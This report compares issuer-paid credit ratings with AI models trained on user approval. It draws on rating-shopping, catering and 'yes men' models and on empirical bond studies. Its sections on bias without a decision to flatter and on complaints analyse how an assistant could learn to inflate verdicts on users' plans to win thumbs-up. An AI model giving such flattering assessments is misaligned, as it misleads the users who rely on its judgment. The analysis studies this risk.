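# What issuer-pays credit ratings show about AI systems trained on their users' approval

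## How credit ratings are paid for and how AI assistants are trained

A credit rating is an opinion about how likely a borrower is to repay a debt. Companies, governments and banks borrow from many lenders at once by selling bonds, and buyers who cannot examine the borrower themselves rely on rating agencies. Moody's, Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch accounted for 95.1% of the world's outstanding bond ratings in 2019, according to Bush (2022) in *Dealing with the conflicts of interest of credit rating agencies*. Most of their income comes from the issuer, the company or bank that sells the bond and whose credit the agency is judging.

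AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude also make judgments about business plans, essays, symptoms and arguments. Developers train them partly on people's reactions to their answers, and sometimes the person reacting is the one whose plan or essay the assistant has just assessed. This report compares assistants with rating agencies because issuers similarly pay the agencies that rate their debt.

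### What a rating claims, and how to test it

S&P's scale runs from AAA down through AA, A, BBB, BB, B, CCC, CC and C to D, which means the borrower has defaulted. Plus and minus signs subdivide the grades from AA to CCC, and a single step, such as from A to A+, is called a notch. Bonds rated BBB− or above are investment grade, and the rest are speculative grade, or "junk". Moody's uses slightly different symbols (Aaa, Aa, A, Baa and so on).

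A letter grade is a weaker claim than it looks. S&P Global Ratings (2025) defines AAA as an "extremely strong" capacity to meet financial commitments, with no percentage attached, and Moody's *Rating Symbols and Definitions* describes ratings as forward-looking opinions of relative credit risk. The agencies also measure slightly different things. White (2013) points out in *An Assessment of the Credit Rating Agencies* that an S&P rating concerns the probability of default, while Moody's and Fitch also consider how much the lender would lose, so two honest agencies can disagree about the same bond.

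Still, anyone can check ratings against later defaults. *Default, Transition, and Recovery* (Serino and Kraemer, 2025), S&P's annual study of its own record, gives default rates for companies in every year since 1981. No AAA company defaulted within a year. The average one-year default rate was 0.05% for companies rated A, 0.14% for BBB, 0.56% for BB, 2.93% for B and 26% for the lowest group, CCC and below. The study summarizes how well the ratings ranked borrowers by default risk as a Gini ratio, which would be 100% for a perfect ranking. The long-run average is 82.9% for defaults within one year and 69.2% for defaults within seven.

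Those are respectable figures, but they measure only how well ratings rank borrowers. If an agency moved every borrower up a notch, the order and the Gini ratio would stay almost the same, but every letter would stand for more risk than before. Detecting rating inflation (ratings systematically higher than the credit risk warrants) requires comparing the same letter across periods, agencies or kinds of debt. For example, S&P Global reports that 0.34% of AAA companies defaulted within five years. The rate was about ten times as high, 3.49%, for AAA securities in structured finance, where a bank pools loans and divides the payments into slices of different risk.

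Such comparisons need care because default rates rise and fall with the economy. The yearly rate among B-rated companies was 13.84% in 1991 and 0.25% in 2007. Defaults among top-rated issuers are so rare that a carelessly assigned AAA might go unnoticed for decades. Researchers therefore also use downgrades, which are more common and come sooner. In 2024, S&P downgraded 5.8% of its corporate issuers, while 1.9% defaulted. But the agency decides when to downgrade, so one that is slow to do it will look more accurate on this test than it is.

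### From subscriptions to fees

John Moody published the first manual of bond ratings in 1909, covering American railroads, and sold it to investors. By the mid-1920s, the firms that later became S&P and Fitch were selling ratings to investors too. The industry was investor-pays for about sixty years, meaning that those who bought or held the debt paid for the ratings. White regards this as a market test that the early agencies passed, because enough people chose to buy their manuals.

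The switch to issuer-pays, in which the issuer chooses and pays the agency, took a few years. S&P began charging municipal borrowers in 1968. Behr, Kisgen and Taillard (2014), in *Did Government Regulations Lower Credit Rating Quality?*, date Moody's change to 1970 and S&P's general change to July 1974. When a *New York Times* reporter asked in 1968 whether the fees might create a conflict of interest, an S&P vice president said they would not. White remarks that nobody has ever thoroughly explored why the agencies switched.

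The usual explanation for the switch to issuers' fees is that cheap photocopying, which arrived in the late 1960s, made it easy for subscribers to pass ratings on to investors who hadn't paid. According to White, news reports of the time show agencies struggling to raise enough revenue from subscribers. Bush adds that investors can free-ride without a copy, because a subscriber who trades on a rating moves the bond's price, which everyone else can see. Theory partly supports this explanation. Cole and Cooley (2023), in *Information Acquisition and Rating Agencies*, model both issuer-pays and investor-pays ratings and find that investor-pays is efficient if it can overcome free-riding, but that too little information is produced if it cannot. The difficulty of charging investors persisted decades later. Kroll and Morningstar each bought a small investor-paid agency in 2010, and by 2013 White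 found both moving towards issuers' fees.

Another explanation for issuer fees is the collapse of the railroad company Penn Central in 1970. The collapse may have made the fees easier to collect, but it cannot have been the origin of the idea, because S&P was already charging municipalities two years earlier. On this account, the collapse alarmed lenders who had taken large borrowers' soundness for granted, so sound companies became willing to pay an outsider to certify them. A creditworthy borrower does gain from an accurate rating that separates it from weaker ones.

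White also suggests regulation as an explanation. By the 1960s banks and insurers worked under rules that referred to ratings, so an issuer without a rating lost some of its largest potential buyers. This explanation also fits the timing only loosely, because the most important of those rules dated from 1936. Probably copying reduced the agencies' income from investors, while regulation, and later the scare of 1970, gave issuers a reason to pay for ratings.

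Besides helping agencies stay solvent, the change let issuers open their books to the agencies they hired, whereas agencies working for investors had mostly public information. Bush counts this access as one of the main gains, and it could in principle have made ratings more accurate. By 2011, the issuer-pays model accounted for 99% of the outstanding ratings from agencies with official status in the United States.

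### Why a high rating has value even when it is wrong

That official status developed in stages. In 1936 federal regulators barred banks from buying bonds that "recognized rating manuals" classed as speculative. State insurance regulators later required insurers with riskier bonds to hold more capital as a cushion against losses. In 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American securities markets, did the same for securities firms. Anyone could have set up a lenient agency and used its ratings, so the SEC accepted ratings only from agencies it had designated as "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations". Moody's, S&P and Fitch received the designation at once. The SEC admitted four more firms over the next 25 years, but mergers had reduced the list to the original three by the end of 2000.

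Under the international bank rules of 2004, a bank using the standard method had to hold five times as much capital against a company's bond rated BBB+ as against one rated AAA. A bank that doubted a bond's AAA rating could still hold less capital against it. The issuer could therefore borrow more cheaply even if its lenders did not fully believe the rating.

There is evidence that markets price this permission separately from the information in a rating. In 2003 the SEC gave official status to DBRS, a Canadian agency that had already rated many issuers. *Do Credit Rating Agencies Inflate Their Ratings?* (Bae, Driss and Roberts, 2017) describes what Darren Kisgen and Philip Strahan found when they followed those issuers. Borrowing costs fell for issuers that DBRS rated higher than Moody's and S&P did, especially near the investment-grade line, but did not change for issuers whose DBRS rating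 was the same or lower. If recognition had simply made investors trust DBRS more, its lower ratings should have started to raise borrowing costs.

It is harder to establish whether official status also made agencies careless. Behr and colleagues compared bonds that Moody's had rated by May 1975 with bonds it first rated between July 1975 and the end of 1978, and followed both groups to the end of 1987. The default rate was 2.18% in the earlier group and 4.28 percentage points higher in the later one. Some of that gap reflects a riskier mix of bonds in the later group, but a smaller, still highly significant gap remains between bonds with the same rating. Lower-rated bonds still defaulted more often than higher-rated ones, so a test of ranking would miss this inflation. Moody's had been charging issuers since 1970, so its switch to issuer payment does not coincide with the 1975 break between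 the groups. However, the earlier bonds had already survived for a time when the comparison began, while the later ones were new, so the result suggests an effect of regulation but does not quite isolate it.

Lawyers and economists have drawn opposite lessons from this history. In *Ratings Reform*, Coffee (2011) distinguishes critics who think agencies trade away their reputation for issuers' fees from critics who blame the "regulatory license", which guarantees agencies customers whatever the quality of their work. If the second group is right, changing who pays would accomplish little. Coffee sides with the first group but admits that many fund managers, like issuers, want inflated ratings. They compete on returns, and a generous rating lets them hold a risky bond with a high yield.

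### How developers train an assistant

An assistant begins as a language model, a program trained on a huge amount of text to predict what comes next. After this stage, called pre-training, the model can continue a document but gives unreliable advice. If someone asks whether a business plan is sound, it may respond with several more questions about business plans. Developers differ in what they do next, but the standard process has four steps.

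1. People write or select good answers to sample requests, and the developer trains the model to produce answers like them. This is fine-tuning.
2. The model generates two or more answers to the same request, and a person marks the one they like better. Many thousands of these choices make up the preference data.
3. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, to predict the choices. It assigns each answer a score, *r*, and the usual formula for the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean an even chance; a gap of one point means 73%, and a gap of two means 88%.
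4. The assistant answers a large stock of requests, the reward model scores the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. This is reinforcement learning. Developers usually subtract a penalty when the assistant drifts far from its fine-tuned version, because the reward model's scores are trustworthy only for answers resembling those that people actually compared.

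The formula in the third step does not include the reason for a rater's choice. A rater may prefer an answer because it is correct, clearly written or pleasant to hear, and the recorded preference is the same in each case.

In the basic method, developers hire raters, who follow written instructions and usually assess answers to other people's questions. Once an assistant is in public use, a developer can also collect feedback from its users, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons under each answer and through behaviour such as asking for a second attempt or abandoning the conversation. This feedback is plentiful and cheap to collect, and it comes from people with real problems. A developer can turn it into more preference data or add it to the reward signal, the score that training pushes the model to increase.

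Approval is only part of the training signal. Developers can often check answers in mathematics and programming automatically, and some have another AI model grade answers against written principles. An assistant rewarded for passing a software test is in a very different position from a rating agency that needs to keep its client.

### Who judges, who relies and who rewards

The comparison is closest when people ask an assistant about their own plans, work or beliefs, because they are then the ones being assessed, like the issuer in a credit rating.

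| Arrangement | Assessed party | Who relies on the judgment | Who supplies the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investor-pays rating | Issuer | Investors and regulators | Investors |
| Issuer-pays rating | Issuer | Investors and regulators | Issuer |
| Assistant trained on hired raters' choices | User | User | Hired raters |
| Assistant trained on users' reactions | User | User | User |

In the bond market, an issuer gains from a rating that is too high, and the investor bears the loss. When a user gives a thumbs-up to an AI assistant's praise for a bad business plan, that same user will lose money on the plan, which ought to be a strong reason to want candour. But the user presses the button within a minute or so of reading the answer, while the business may take two years to fail. There is also nobody else in the conversation with money at stake who might doubt the verdict and ask for another.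 These differences raise the question of whether a reward from the assessed party still pushes verdicts upwards when that party also bears the loss.

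## How the party being judged can bend the verdict

An issuer can end up with a rating that is too high even when every agency it approaches is honest, by collecting several opinions and publishing only the best one. This is called rating shopping. In rating catering, the agency itself loosens its judgment to win or keep the business. Bias can also arise without such calculation, when an evaluator repeats whatever earned approval last time or when its boss rewards agreement.

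### Publishing the best of several honest ratings

Suppose a bond deserves an A and two agencies rate it independently. Each agency is right on average, and its errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of one notch, so about two-thirds of its ratings fall within a notch of the truth. (Real ratings come in whole notches, which this example ignores.) The mean of the two ratings is also right on average, and the higher rating exceeds it by half the gap between them. That gap averages 2/√π, or 1.13 notches, so an issuer that always publishes the higher rating gets one that is 0.56 notches too high on average. If it picks the highest of three ratings, the average error is 0.85 notches, and with ten it is 1.54.

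The excess grows in proportion to the agencies' errors. If the standard deviation of those errors is a quarter of a notch, the better of two ratings is only 0.14 notches too high. If it is two notches, the excess is 1.13 notches. Skreta and Veldkamp (2009), in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity*, use this relationship to explain why complaints of inflated ratings became so widespread only after 2007, even though issuers had been paying for ratings since the early 1970s. They define a complex asset as one whose ratings contain more noise, and argue that the mix of securities had shifted toward complex ones. Banks sold under $10 billion of collateralized debt obligations (CDOs), a complicated kind of structured finance, in 2000 and nearly $200 billion in 2006.

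In this model, the issuer sometimes publishes the lower rating too. It pays one fee to see a "shadow rating", a private preliminary opinion, and another to publish it. Investors dislike risk, so they pay more for a bond when a second rating tells them more about it, but a low second rating also reduces their estimate of what the bond is worth. The issuer may therefore gain by publishing both ratings when they are close, but it publishes only the higher one when they are far apart. Because ratings of complex securities vary more, greater complexity can make shopping more frequent as well as more rewarding, and an issuer that expects to shop may even design a more complex security to get a wider spread of opinions. But once ratings are so noisy that investors ignore them, issuers stop buying them and the bias disappears.

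(One figure in the paper needs correcting. A footnote puts the average excess of the better of two ratings at 1/π standard deviations, or 0.32, when it should be 1/√π. The slip shifts the thresholds in a numerical example but does not affect the argument.)

The theory's weak point is its assumption that investors do not correct for the shopping. An investor who knew about it could discount every rating by half a notch, or treat a missing second rating as bad news. Issuers with a respectable second rating would then publish it to escape suspicion, and eventually no issuer could hide a bad one. Skreta and Veldkamp reply that investors had learned from decades of simple bonds that published ratings were about right, and needed time to notice that the bonds had changed. That is plausible, but it means the theory describes only a transition. They accept this, and suggest that the problem may disappear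 once investors start to suspect that ratings are being withheld.

Shopping inflates ratings less if the agencies use similar data and models, because they then share part of each error and the issuer can exploit only the part on which they differ. With a correlation of 0.5 between the errors, the better of two ratings is 0.40 notches too high, compared with 0.56 if the errors are independent. But shared errors can inflate every rating even without shopping, for example if all the agencies underestimate how often mortgages default together.

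The model also implies that competition among agencies leaves the bias the same or makes it worse, because more agencies give the issuer more chances at a high rating. It further implies that an investor who buys ratings has little reason to shop for a high one. A fund that may hold only investment-grade bonds would welcome a generous rating, but it has no reason to ignore the lower ones when it decides how much to bid.

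The same arithmetic applies when someone chooses between two answers from an AI assistant. Suppose the assistant's verdicts on a business plan are right on average but vary by a notch from one attempt to the next, and the plan's owner always marks the kinder one as better. The preferred answers are then 0.56 notches too favourable on average. In the bond market, this bias doesn't grow, because the issuer's choice doesn't change the agencies' standards. But a developer who trains the assistant on the owner's choices moves it towards kinder answers, so the next pair will be more favourable on average before the owner chooses.

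### Trading reputation for fees

Complex assets also give an agency room to cater to issuers. Skreta and Veldkamp point out in *Did Asset Complexity Trigger Ratings Bias?* (2009) that an issuer can exert little pressure when clear guidelines lead every agency to the same rating. When the rating depends on judgment, an agency can defend several ratings and can choose the one its client prefers.

Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, model what the agency does with that freedom. An investment is good or bad with equal probability. A good one never defaults, and a bad one defaults with probability *p*. The agency receives a private signal that is right with probability *e*, and proposes a rating. The issuer pays the fee, *F*, only if it decides to publish, and no issuer pays to publish a bad rating, so an agency that is honest about a bad investment earns nothing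 from it. If the agency calls the investment good and it defaults, investors discover the lie and the agency loses its future profits, *R*. An agency with a bad signal therefore inflates the rating when

*F* > *e* × *p* × *R*.

Suppose the agency's future profits are worth ten fees, its signal is right 90% of the time, and bad investments default 20% of the time. The expected loss from lying is 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 fees, more than the one fee gained, so the agency stays honest. If the default probability falls to 10% in a boom, the expected loss drops to 0.9 fees and the agency inflates the rating. It also inflates in normal times if refusing a large client would cost it three fees' worth of business.

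The fee itself rises with the number of investors the rating can mislead. Bolton and colleagues divide investors into sophisticated ones, who realise when an agency is calling everything good, and trusting ones, who take ratings at face value. If all investors were sophisticated, an inflated rating would persuade nobody and no issuer would pay for it. Pension fund managers whose pay hardly depends on their returns are one example of trusting investors. Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, think regulation, such as the capital rules that favour AAA bonds, is the most sensible reason to expect such investors. Inflated ratings are a greater danger in booms, when more investors are trusting and fewer bad investments default.

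Agency executives have long said that no fee is worth their reputation. For a single ordinary bond this is persuasive. Jeon and Lovo put the usual fee at 0.04% to 0.05% of the amount borrowed, or up to $100,000 on a $200 million bond, while Moody's made a net profit of $701 million in 2007. But this argument assumes that a default always exposes a lie, and in practice one default reveals very little. Langohr (2010), in *Credit Rating Agencies*, explains that judging the quality of a rating such as Baa1 requires comparing expected and actual defaults over a large sample of bonds. The fee for one bond can also understate what an agency stands to lose, because a few arrangers may bring in most of the business. Bolton and colleagues cite a sample of subprime mortgage securities in which 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of it.

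The agency that investors trust most may also be the one most tempted to inflate its ratings. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) treats reputation as something that an agency builds up and can later exploit. Investors do not know whether the agency is committed to the truth or behaves well only while that is profitable. The more they believe in its commitment, the more it can charge for a high rating, and the more an opportunistic agency gains by selling one that the issuer does not deserve. If most of an opportunistic agency's income comes from sources other than rating complex products, the fear of losing that income keeps it honest. If rating complex products is a major source of income, it is lax some of the time whatever its reputation, and it inflates every time once its reputation is good enough.

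Jeon and Lovo also survey models in which reputation fails for other reasons. A new agency that must establish itself quickly may be unable to make honest ratings credible. An agency that doubts its own information may ignore it and give the rating most people would expect, because that rating is most likely to look right later. Cole and Cooley, however, argue in *Rating Agencies* that reputation keeps issuer-paid ratings sound in equilibrium, although issuers' freedom to withhold ratings still distorts what investors see. The disagreement is largely about how fast investors find out about bad ratings and how much business the agency then loses, and theory cannot settle it.

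Competition has mixed effects on catering. With two agencies, a second good rating adds less than the first, so each agency can charge less for inflating and has less reason to do it. But each also has smaller future profits to protect, which makes inflating less risky. Competition also makes shopping easier, which is why Bolton and colleagues find that a single agency often serves the market better than two. In their model, making issuers pay before they learn the rating removes the agency's reason to inflate, but shopping continues unless issuers must also disclose every rating they obtain. Catering and shopping look alike in a list of published ratings, so research on pre-2008 mortgage securities has had to find ways to separate them.

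### Bias without a decision to flatter

The agencies in these models weigh costs and benefits and then decide to mislead. An evaluator can reach the same result without deciding anything. Suppose it adds a bias of *b* notches to its verdicts and receives, on average,

*s*·*b* − ½·*d*·*c*·*b*².

Here *s* is the weight given to the assessed party's approval, *d* is the chance that someone later checks the verdict, and *c* sets the penalty for an error that is found. The penalty rises with the square of the error because large errors are harder to excuse than small ones. Skreta and Veldkamp use a similar squared penalty in an appendix on agencies that bias their own ratings.

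The reward is highest when a little more bias would add as much to expected penalties as to approval, that is, when *s* = *d*·*c*·*b*. The best bias is therefore *b* = *s*/(*d*·*c*). With the invented values *s* = 1, *d* = 0.1 and *c* = 5, the best bias is 1/(0.1 × 5) = 2 notches. Doubling the chance of a check to 0.2 halves the best bias to one notch.

| Bias (notches) | Approval | Net reward if *d* = 0.1 | Net reward if *d* = 0.2 |
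|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.38 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.94 | 0.38 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2.5 | 2.5 | 0.94 | −0.63 |

An evaluator can come to inflate its verdicts without knowing any of these quantities. It might start with honest verdicts, occasionally try being half a notch kinder or harsher, and keep whichever version earns more on average. With *d* = 0.1, its inflation would rise from 0 to 2 notches in half-notch steps and stop there, because a step in either direction would earn less. Reinforcement learning works in much this way. A rating agency could drift similarly if it kept the methods that brought in business and dropped the ones that lost it, even if no analyst ever chose to inflate a rating.

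An evaluator learning by trial and error finds this point only after enough trials. If one verdict in ten is checked, there is about a one-in-three chance that ten in a row will go unchecked, and during such a run the evaluator learns only that lenient verdicts are rewarded. Rare checks with heavy penalties therefore train the evaluator less effectively than the formula suggests, even if *d*·*c* is the same.

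A user's losses from a bad plan restrain the assistant only if they feed back into its training. If nobody connects the failure to the original answer, *d* is zero no matter how much the user has lost.

Some of the results depend on the squared penalty. The first small amount of flattery adds almost nothing to a squared penalty, so any positive weight on approval produces some bias. If the penalty were proportional to the error, the evaluator would be honest whenever *d*·*c* exceeded *s* and would inflate without limit whenever *d*·*c* was less than *s*. An AI developer's penalty for drifting from the fine-tuned model also limits the bias. If that penalty is ½·*k*·*b*², the best bias becomes *s*/(*d*·*c* + *k*), which is one notch in the example when *k* = 0.5. However, it keeps the assistant near its starting point even if that point was inaccurate.

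People may also tire of flattery. Suppose approval rises up to a bias of *m* notches and then levels off, so that the first term becomes *s* times the smaller of *b* and *m*. Bias beyond *m* raises the penalty without gaining more approval, so the best bias is the smaller of *m* and *s*/(*d*·*c*). If *m* = 1, the evaluator in the example settles at one notch instead of two, and it stays there even if checks become much rarer. But raising *d* from 0.1 to 0.2 no longer reduces the bias, because the cap already holds it to one notch. The bias falls only when *d* rises above 0.2, and at *d* = 0.4 it is half a notch. For a user who wants an accurate verdict and doesn't reward a kinder one, *m* is zero and so is the bias. Experiments would be needed to find *m* for real users.

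### Rewards for agreement, and complaints that never come

An evaluator may also lean towards what its judge already believes, which need not be favourable to anyone. Prendergast's *A Theory of "Yes Men"* (1993) shows how this can happen even when the boss wants the truth. In Robin Hanson's explanation of the model (*Why Yes Men*, on the blog Overcoming Bias), a boss has a rough estimate of some quantity and hires a worker to investigate it. Nobody will ever learn the true figure, so the boss can only reward careful work by paying according to how close the worker's answer comes to the boss's own. That gives the worker a reason to find out what the boss thinks. If the worker's analysis says that a project will take twelve months but the boss is known to expect six, the best-paid answer is six, and the boss learns nothing from the analysis.

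Firms may therefore do better to forgo incentive pay, accepting less effort in return for honesty. Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) dispute this in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts*, showing that a well-designed contract can secure both effort and honesty. In *On young Turks and yes men*, Häfner and Taylor (2022) again find that paying an adviser to do research gives the adviser reason to misreport the size of the results, but not their direction. The trade-off may be avoidable, but not by simply rewarding agreement.

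Hanson also objects that a sensible boss in the model would hide any opinion until the worker had reported, whereas real bosses with yes-men tend to announce theirs. He suspects they do so because their own bosses judge them by whether their subordinates agree. AI users often reveal their opinions too, if only by how they phrase a question. Hired raters only partly solve this problem. They have no stake in someone else's business plan, but when they cannot tell which answer is correct, they may prefer the one that matches what they already thought.

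Complaints expose errors, but they can also make judgments worse. *The Limits of Bureaucratic Efficiency* (Prendergast, 2003) shows why by considering officials who decide whether to grant someone a benefit, such as a medical procedure or a residence permit. Applicants complain when an official wrongly refuses them, but not when an official wrongly approves them. If managers mainly investigate complaints, officials are safest giving applicants what they want.

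In another illustration with invented numbers, an official is 70% sure that an applicant does not qualify. Managers investigate 80% of cases with a complaint and 10% of cases without one, and the official loses 10 points for each error they find. A refusal has a 30% chance of being wrong, and a wrongly refused applicant complains, so the expected penalty is 0.3 × 0.8 × 10 = 2.4 points. An approval has a 70% chance of being wrong but draws no complaint, so the expected penalty is only 0.7 × 0.1 × 10 = 0.7 points. The official therefore approves the claim to avoid the larger penalty, even though the applicant probably does not qualify.

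Managers could restore honesty here by checking more than 34% of the cases that draw no complaint, or by investigating fewer than 23% of the complaints. The official could also wait for more evidence, and would refuse once about 89% sure. Prendergast finds that a bureaucracy doing its best will use policies of all these kinds. It will therefore ignore some justified complaints, check cases that seem to need no checking, and take too long to decide. People often complain about these faults in bureaucracies, but in his model they result from making officials willing to refuse.

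An assistant's users are in a similar position to the applicants. They have good reason to press the thumbs-down button when a verdict is too harsh but little reason when it is too kind, so their complaints help catch only the harsh mistakes. The users' case is worse in one respect. Prendergast's applicants know whether they qualify, and in his model they complain only when the official has made a mistake. A user who asks whether a plan is sound usually does not know, and may complain about correct criticism.

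*Consumers and Agency Problems* (Prendergast, 2002) finds that customer feedback improves decisions when customers want the same outcome as the organisation, and can do harm when they want something else. Someone who asks an AI assistant for a working program wants the same thing as the assistant's developer, so a complaint that the program crashes is useful. But the same person may dislike an accurate verdict on their first novel, even though the developer wants the assistant to give one.

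## Corporate bonds: what changed when payment, competition and side fees changed

From 1970 to July 1974, issuers paid Moody's for its ratings while S&P still charged investors. The two agencies rated many of the same American corporate bonds, so comparing their ratings comes close to an experiment on how issuer payment affects ratings.

### Two ways of paying for the same bond's rating

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, studied bonds issued between 1971 and 1978. To isolate the effect of S&P's switch to charging issuers, they compared its rating of each bond with Moody's rating of the same bond. S&P's average ratings before and after the switch would show little on their own, because the economy and the mix of borrowers also changed in those years. A recession should lower both agencies' ratings and leave the gap between them about the same,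 while the switch should change only S&P's ratings.

Before S&P switched to charging issuers, its ratings were lower than Moody's. Afterwards they rose to match Moody's. Jiang and colleagues estimate the average rise at about 20% of a rating category, as if S&P had moved one bond in five up by a whole category. This cut the interest rate by roughly 0.1 percentage points, which saved the issuer $51,000 a year. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds that were likely to bring it larger fees or that had weaker credit quality, whose issuers had more to gain from a higher rating.

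A general change in S&P's methods would not easily explain that pattern. The official status that the SEC created in 1975 would not easily explain it either, since both agencies received it at the same time. If Moody's own standards slipped after 1975, as Behr and colleagues found, then the Moody's ratings used as the benchmark were also rising, and S&P's ratings rose by more than the comparison shows.

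Access to issuers' books may also have made the higher ratings better informed. *The impact of issuer pay on corporate bond rating properties* (Bonsall, 2014) found that more optimistic ratings from issuer-paid agencies predicted higher profits later. After adopting issuer-pays, agencies also predicted default more accurately and promptly, relative to investor-paid agencies. But a company's books should reveal bad news as well as good, so access to them would raise S&P's average rating only if S&P had previously marked companies down for what it could not see. A cautious analyst might well have done that to weak borrowers, but it is harder to see why the analyst would have done it to the borrowers about to pay the largest fees. S&P probably gained both information and a reason to be generous. Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's ratings with another agency's, so their result cannot show how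 much of the rise was undeserved.

### Ratings when there was no new business to win

Even if issuers' fees pushed ratings up in 1974, removing the fees might not bring them down again. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, argues that it would not. He tests this using the period from July 2007 to June 2009, when the market for new subprime bonds (those backed by mortgages to risky borrowers) shut down. Banks sold $509 billion of subprime bonds in 2006, $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost none after that. S&P still had to keep updating its ratings of existing bonds, but lenient ratings could no longer win it new subprime deals.

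In April 2008, analysts at the bank UBS expected 292 of the 400 bonds behind a widely used set of market indices to lose at least some principal. S&P still rated 96 of those 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. It gave only 29 of them a CC, the rating that Lucas considers right for a bond destined to default. In July the analysts named 257 bonds they expected to lose everything, and all 257 eventually did. S&P still rated 39 of them investment grade that month. Lucas was an analyst at UBS at the time, so he is comparing S&P's ratings with his own employer's forecasts, but those forecasts were, if anything, too mild.

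He concludes that S&P had made money for decades without needing to be good at credit analysis, and could no longer do it well when it finally had reason to. The episode supports only the narrower claim that ratings do not quickly correct themselves when new deals dry up. It does not test another way of paying for ratings, because issuers still paid S&P in every other market, and each downgrade meant admitting that an earlier rating had been wrong. The agencies also differed for reasons that had nothing to do with who paid them, since issuers paid Fitch too. S&P and Fitch both rated 134 of the bonds that UBS expected to default in April 2008, and Fitch had 38% of them at CC or C, compared with 15% for S&P.

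Still, Lucas is right that removing a bad incentive doesn't supply a good one. An evaluator that has learned leniency by trial and error will unlearn it only as fast as someone catches its errors. He proposes keeping issuers' fees but capping them at, for example, what investors pay the same agency for research. He estimates that issuers' rating fees are now about 20 times that amount.

### The arrival of a third agency

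Fitch was a minor agency until new managers recapitalised it in 1989. It then grew through mergers and by winning business, and its share of ratings in the median industry rose from under a tenth in 1997 to about a third in 2007. Its growth varied by industry. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, its average share rose from 17% to 42% in real estate, but only from 12% to 15% in most of the transport industry. In *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?*, Becker and Milbourn (2011) used these differences to study how S&P's and Moody's ratings changed where Fitch became a stronger rival. They calculated Fitch's share in each industry and year from about 1.1 million bond ratings issued between 1995 and 2006.

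Where Fitch's market share rose by 14 percentage points (one standard deviation), companies' ratings rose by an average of 0.19 notches, or one notch for about one company in five. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself over time and allowed for changes in its accounts, the figure fell to about one in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, it was one in 17. The effect was larger for companies with more debt, which have more to gain from a high rating.

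The ratings also became less informative. Becker and Milbourn compared industries and years in which Fitch's share was fairly low, at 13%, with others in which it was fairly high, at 31%. The relationship between ratings and the yields that investors demanded was about a third weaker where the share was high. For defaults, the contrast looks even starker. Speculative-grade companies were 7.7 times as likely as investment-grade ones to default within three years where Fitch's share was low, but only 2.2 times as likely where it was high. The published coefficients imply roughly these default rates:

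| Companies' rating | Fitch's share 13% | Fitch's share 31% |
|---|---|---|
| Speculative grade | 2.4% | 1.0% |
| Investment grade | 0.3% | 0.5% |

Most of the change comes from speculative-grade companies, which defaulted less often where Fitch had a larger market share. Rating inflation alone should have raised the default rate in this group, because it moves the best companies into investment grade and leaves the weaker ones behind. Timing is a more likely cause, since Fitch's share grew over the period and this regression does not control for good and bad years.

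Becker and Milbourn's other regressions are therefore better evidence. In one that controls for the year, the industry and the company's accounts, the relationship between ratings and default is almost two-thirds weaker when Fitch's share is high. In the strictest version, the effect is smaller and borderline statistically significant. The sample includes only 186 defaults, which may be why the result isn't clearer.

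Becker and Milbourn also looked for signs that Fitch had grown fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway, but found no link between its share and an industry's borrowing or profits. They doubt that rating shopping explains the result either, because S&P and Moody's rate almost every public corporate bond in the United States whether or not the issuer pays. An issuer can therefore add a Fitch rating but cannot suppress a harsh one from the other two. They favour the explanation that a new rival gives the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations, as in the model by Bolton and colleagues.

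Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) dispute the basic finding in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* They also measured competition by Fitch's market share, but found no relation between it and ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries. Becker and Milbourn had already controlled for lasting differences between broad industries, so a hidden cause of their result would have to change over time or operate within those broad groups. Such a cause is possible, and it could account for the estimated effect on rating levels because that effect is small.

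Stock-market pressure, as well as competition, may have affected ratings. Moody's became a separate listed company in 2000. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2014), in *Did Going Public Impair Moody's Credit Ratings?*, found that Moody's ratings then became more favourable to issuers than S&P's, especially for clients that posed a greater conflict of interest. They found little evidence that the higher ratings were more informative.

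By contrast, Harrison Hong and Marcin Kacperczyk found that competition improved the work of stock analysts, in research that Becker and Milbourn cite. Institutional investors pay stock analysts indirectly, and the analysts' forecasts can be checked within months, whereas a bond may not mature until ten or twenty years after an agency first rates it.

### Paying an agency for more than the rating

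Agencies also sell issuers advice on managing risk, on regulation and on how a planned merger would affect their rating. In 2001 Fitch's chief executive said his firm had considered selling this last service and seen a potential conflict, because an agency that has promised a AAA rating will find it harder to change its mind. Fitch began selling the service in 2002.

Since 2010, Indian law has required rating agencies to disclose which issuers buy other services from them and how much they pay. *Non-rating revenue and conflicts of interest* (Baghai and Becker, 2018) used these disclosures to compare ratings of the same company in the same year by two agencies, only one of which sold it other services. That agency's rating was 0.3 notches higher on average, a difference that the company's size, industry and financial health cannot explain. Ratings were higher when the payments were larger,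 and the effect was especially large near important thresholds such as BBB−. Issuers also pay for the ratings themselves, so the study measures only the added effect of paying for other services.

Companies that bought other services from the agency rating them defaulted more often within a year than others with the same rating, and the difference grew with the amount they paid. This suggests that the agency's optimism was not justified by better knowledge of them. The 1974 comparison lacks such evidence, so the Indian study is more convincing.

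The default rates do not show whether the payment or the generous rating came first. A company might give its consulting business to whichever of several honest agencies was most optimistic. As with rating shopping, that agency's rating would then tend to be too high, and the company would default more often than the rating implied. The agencies would still learn much the same lesson, that optimism brings in business.

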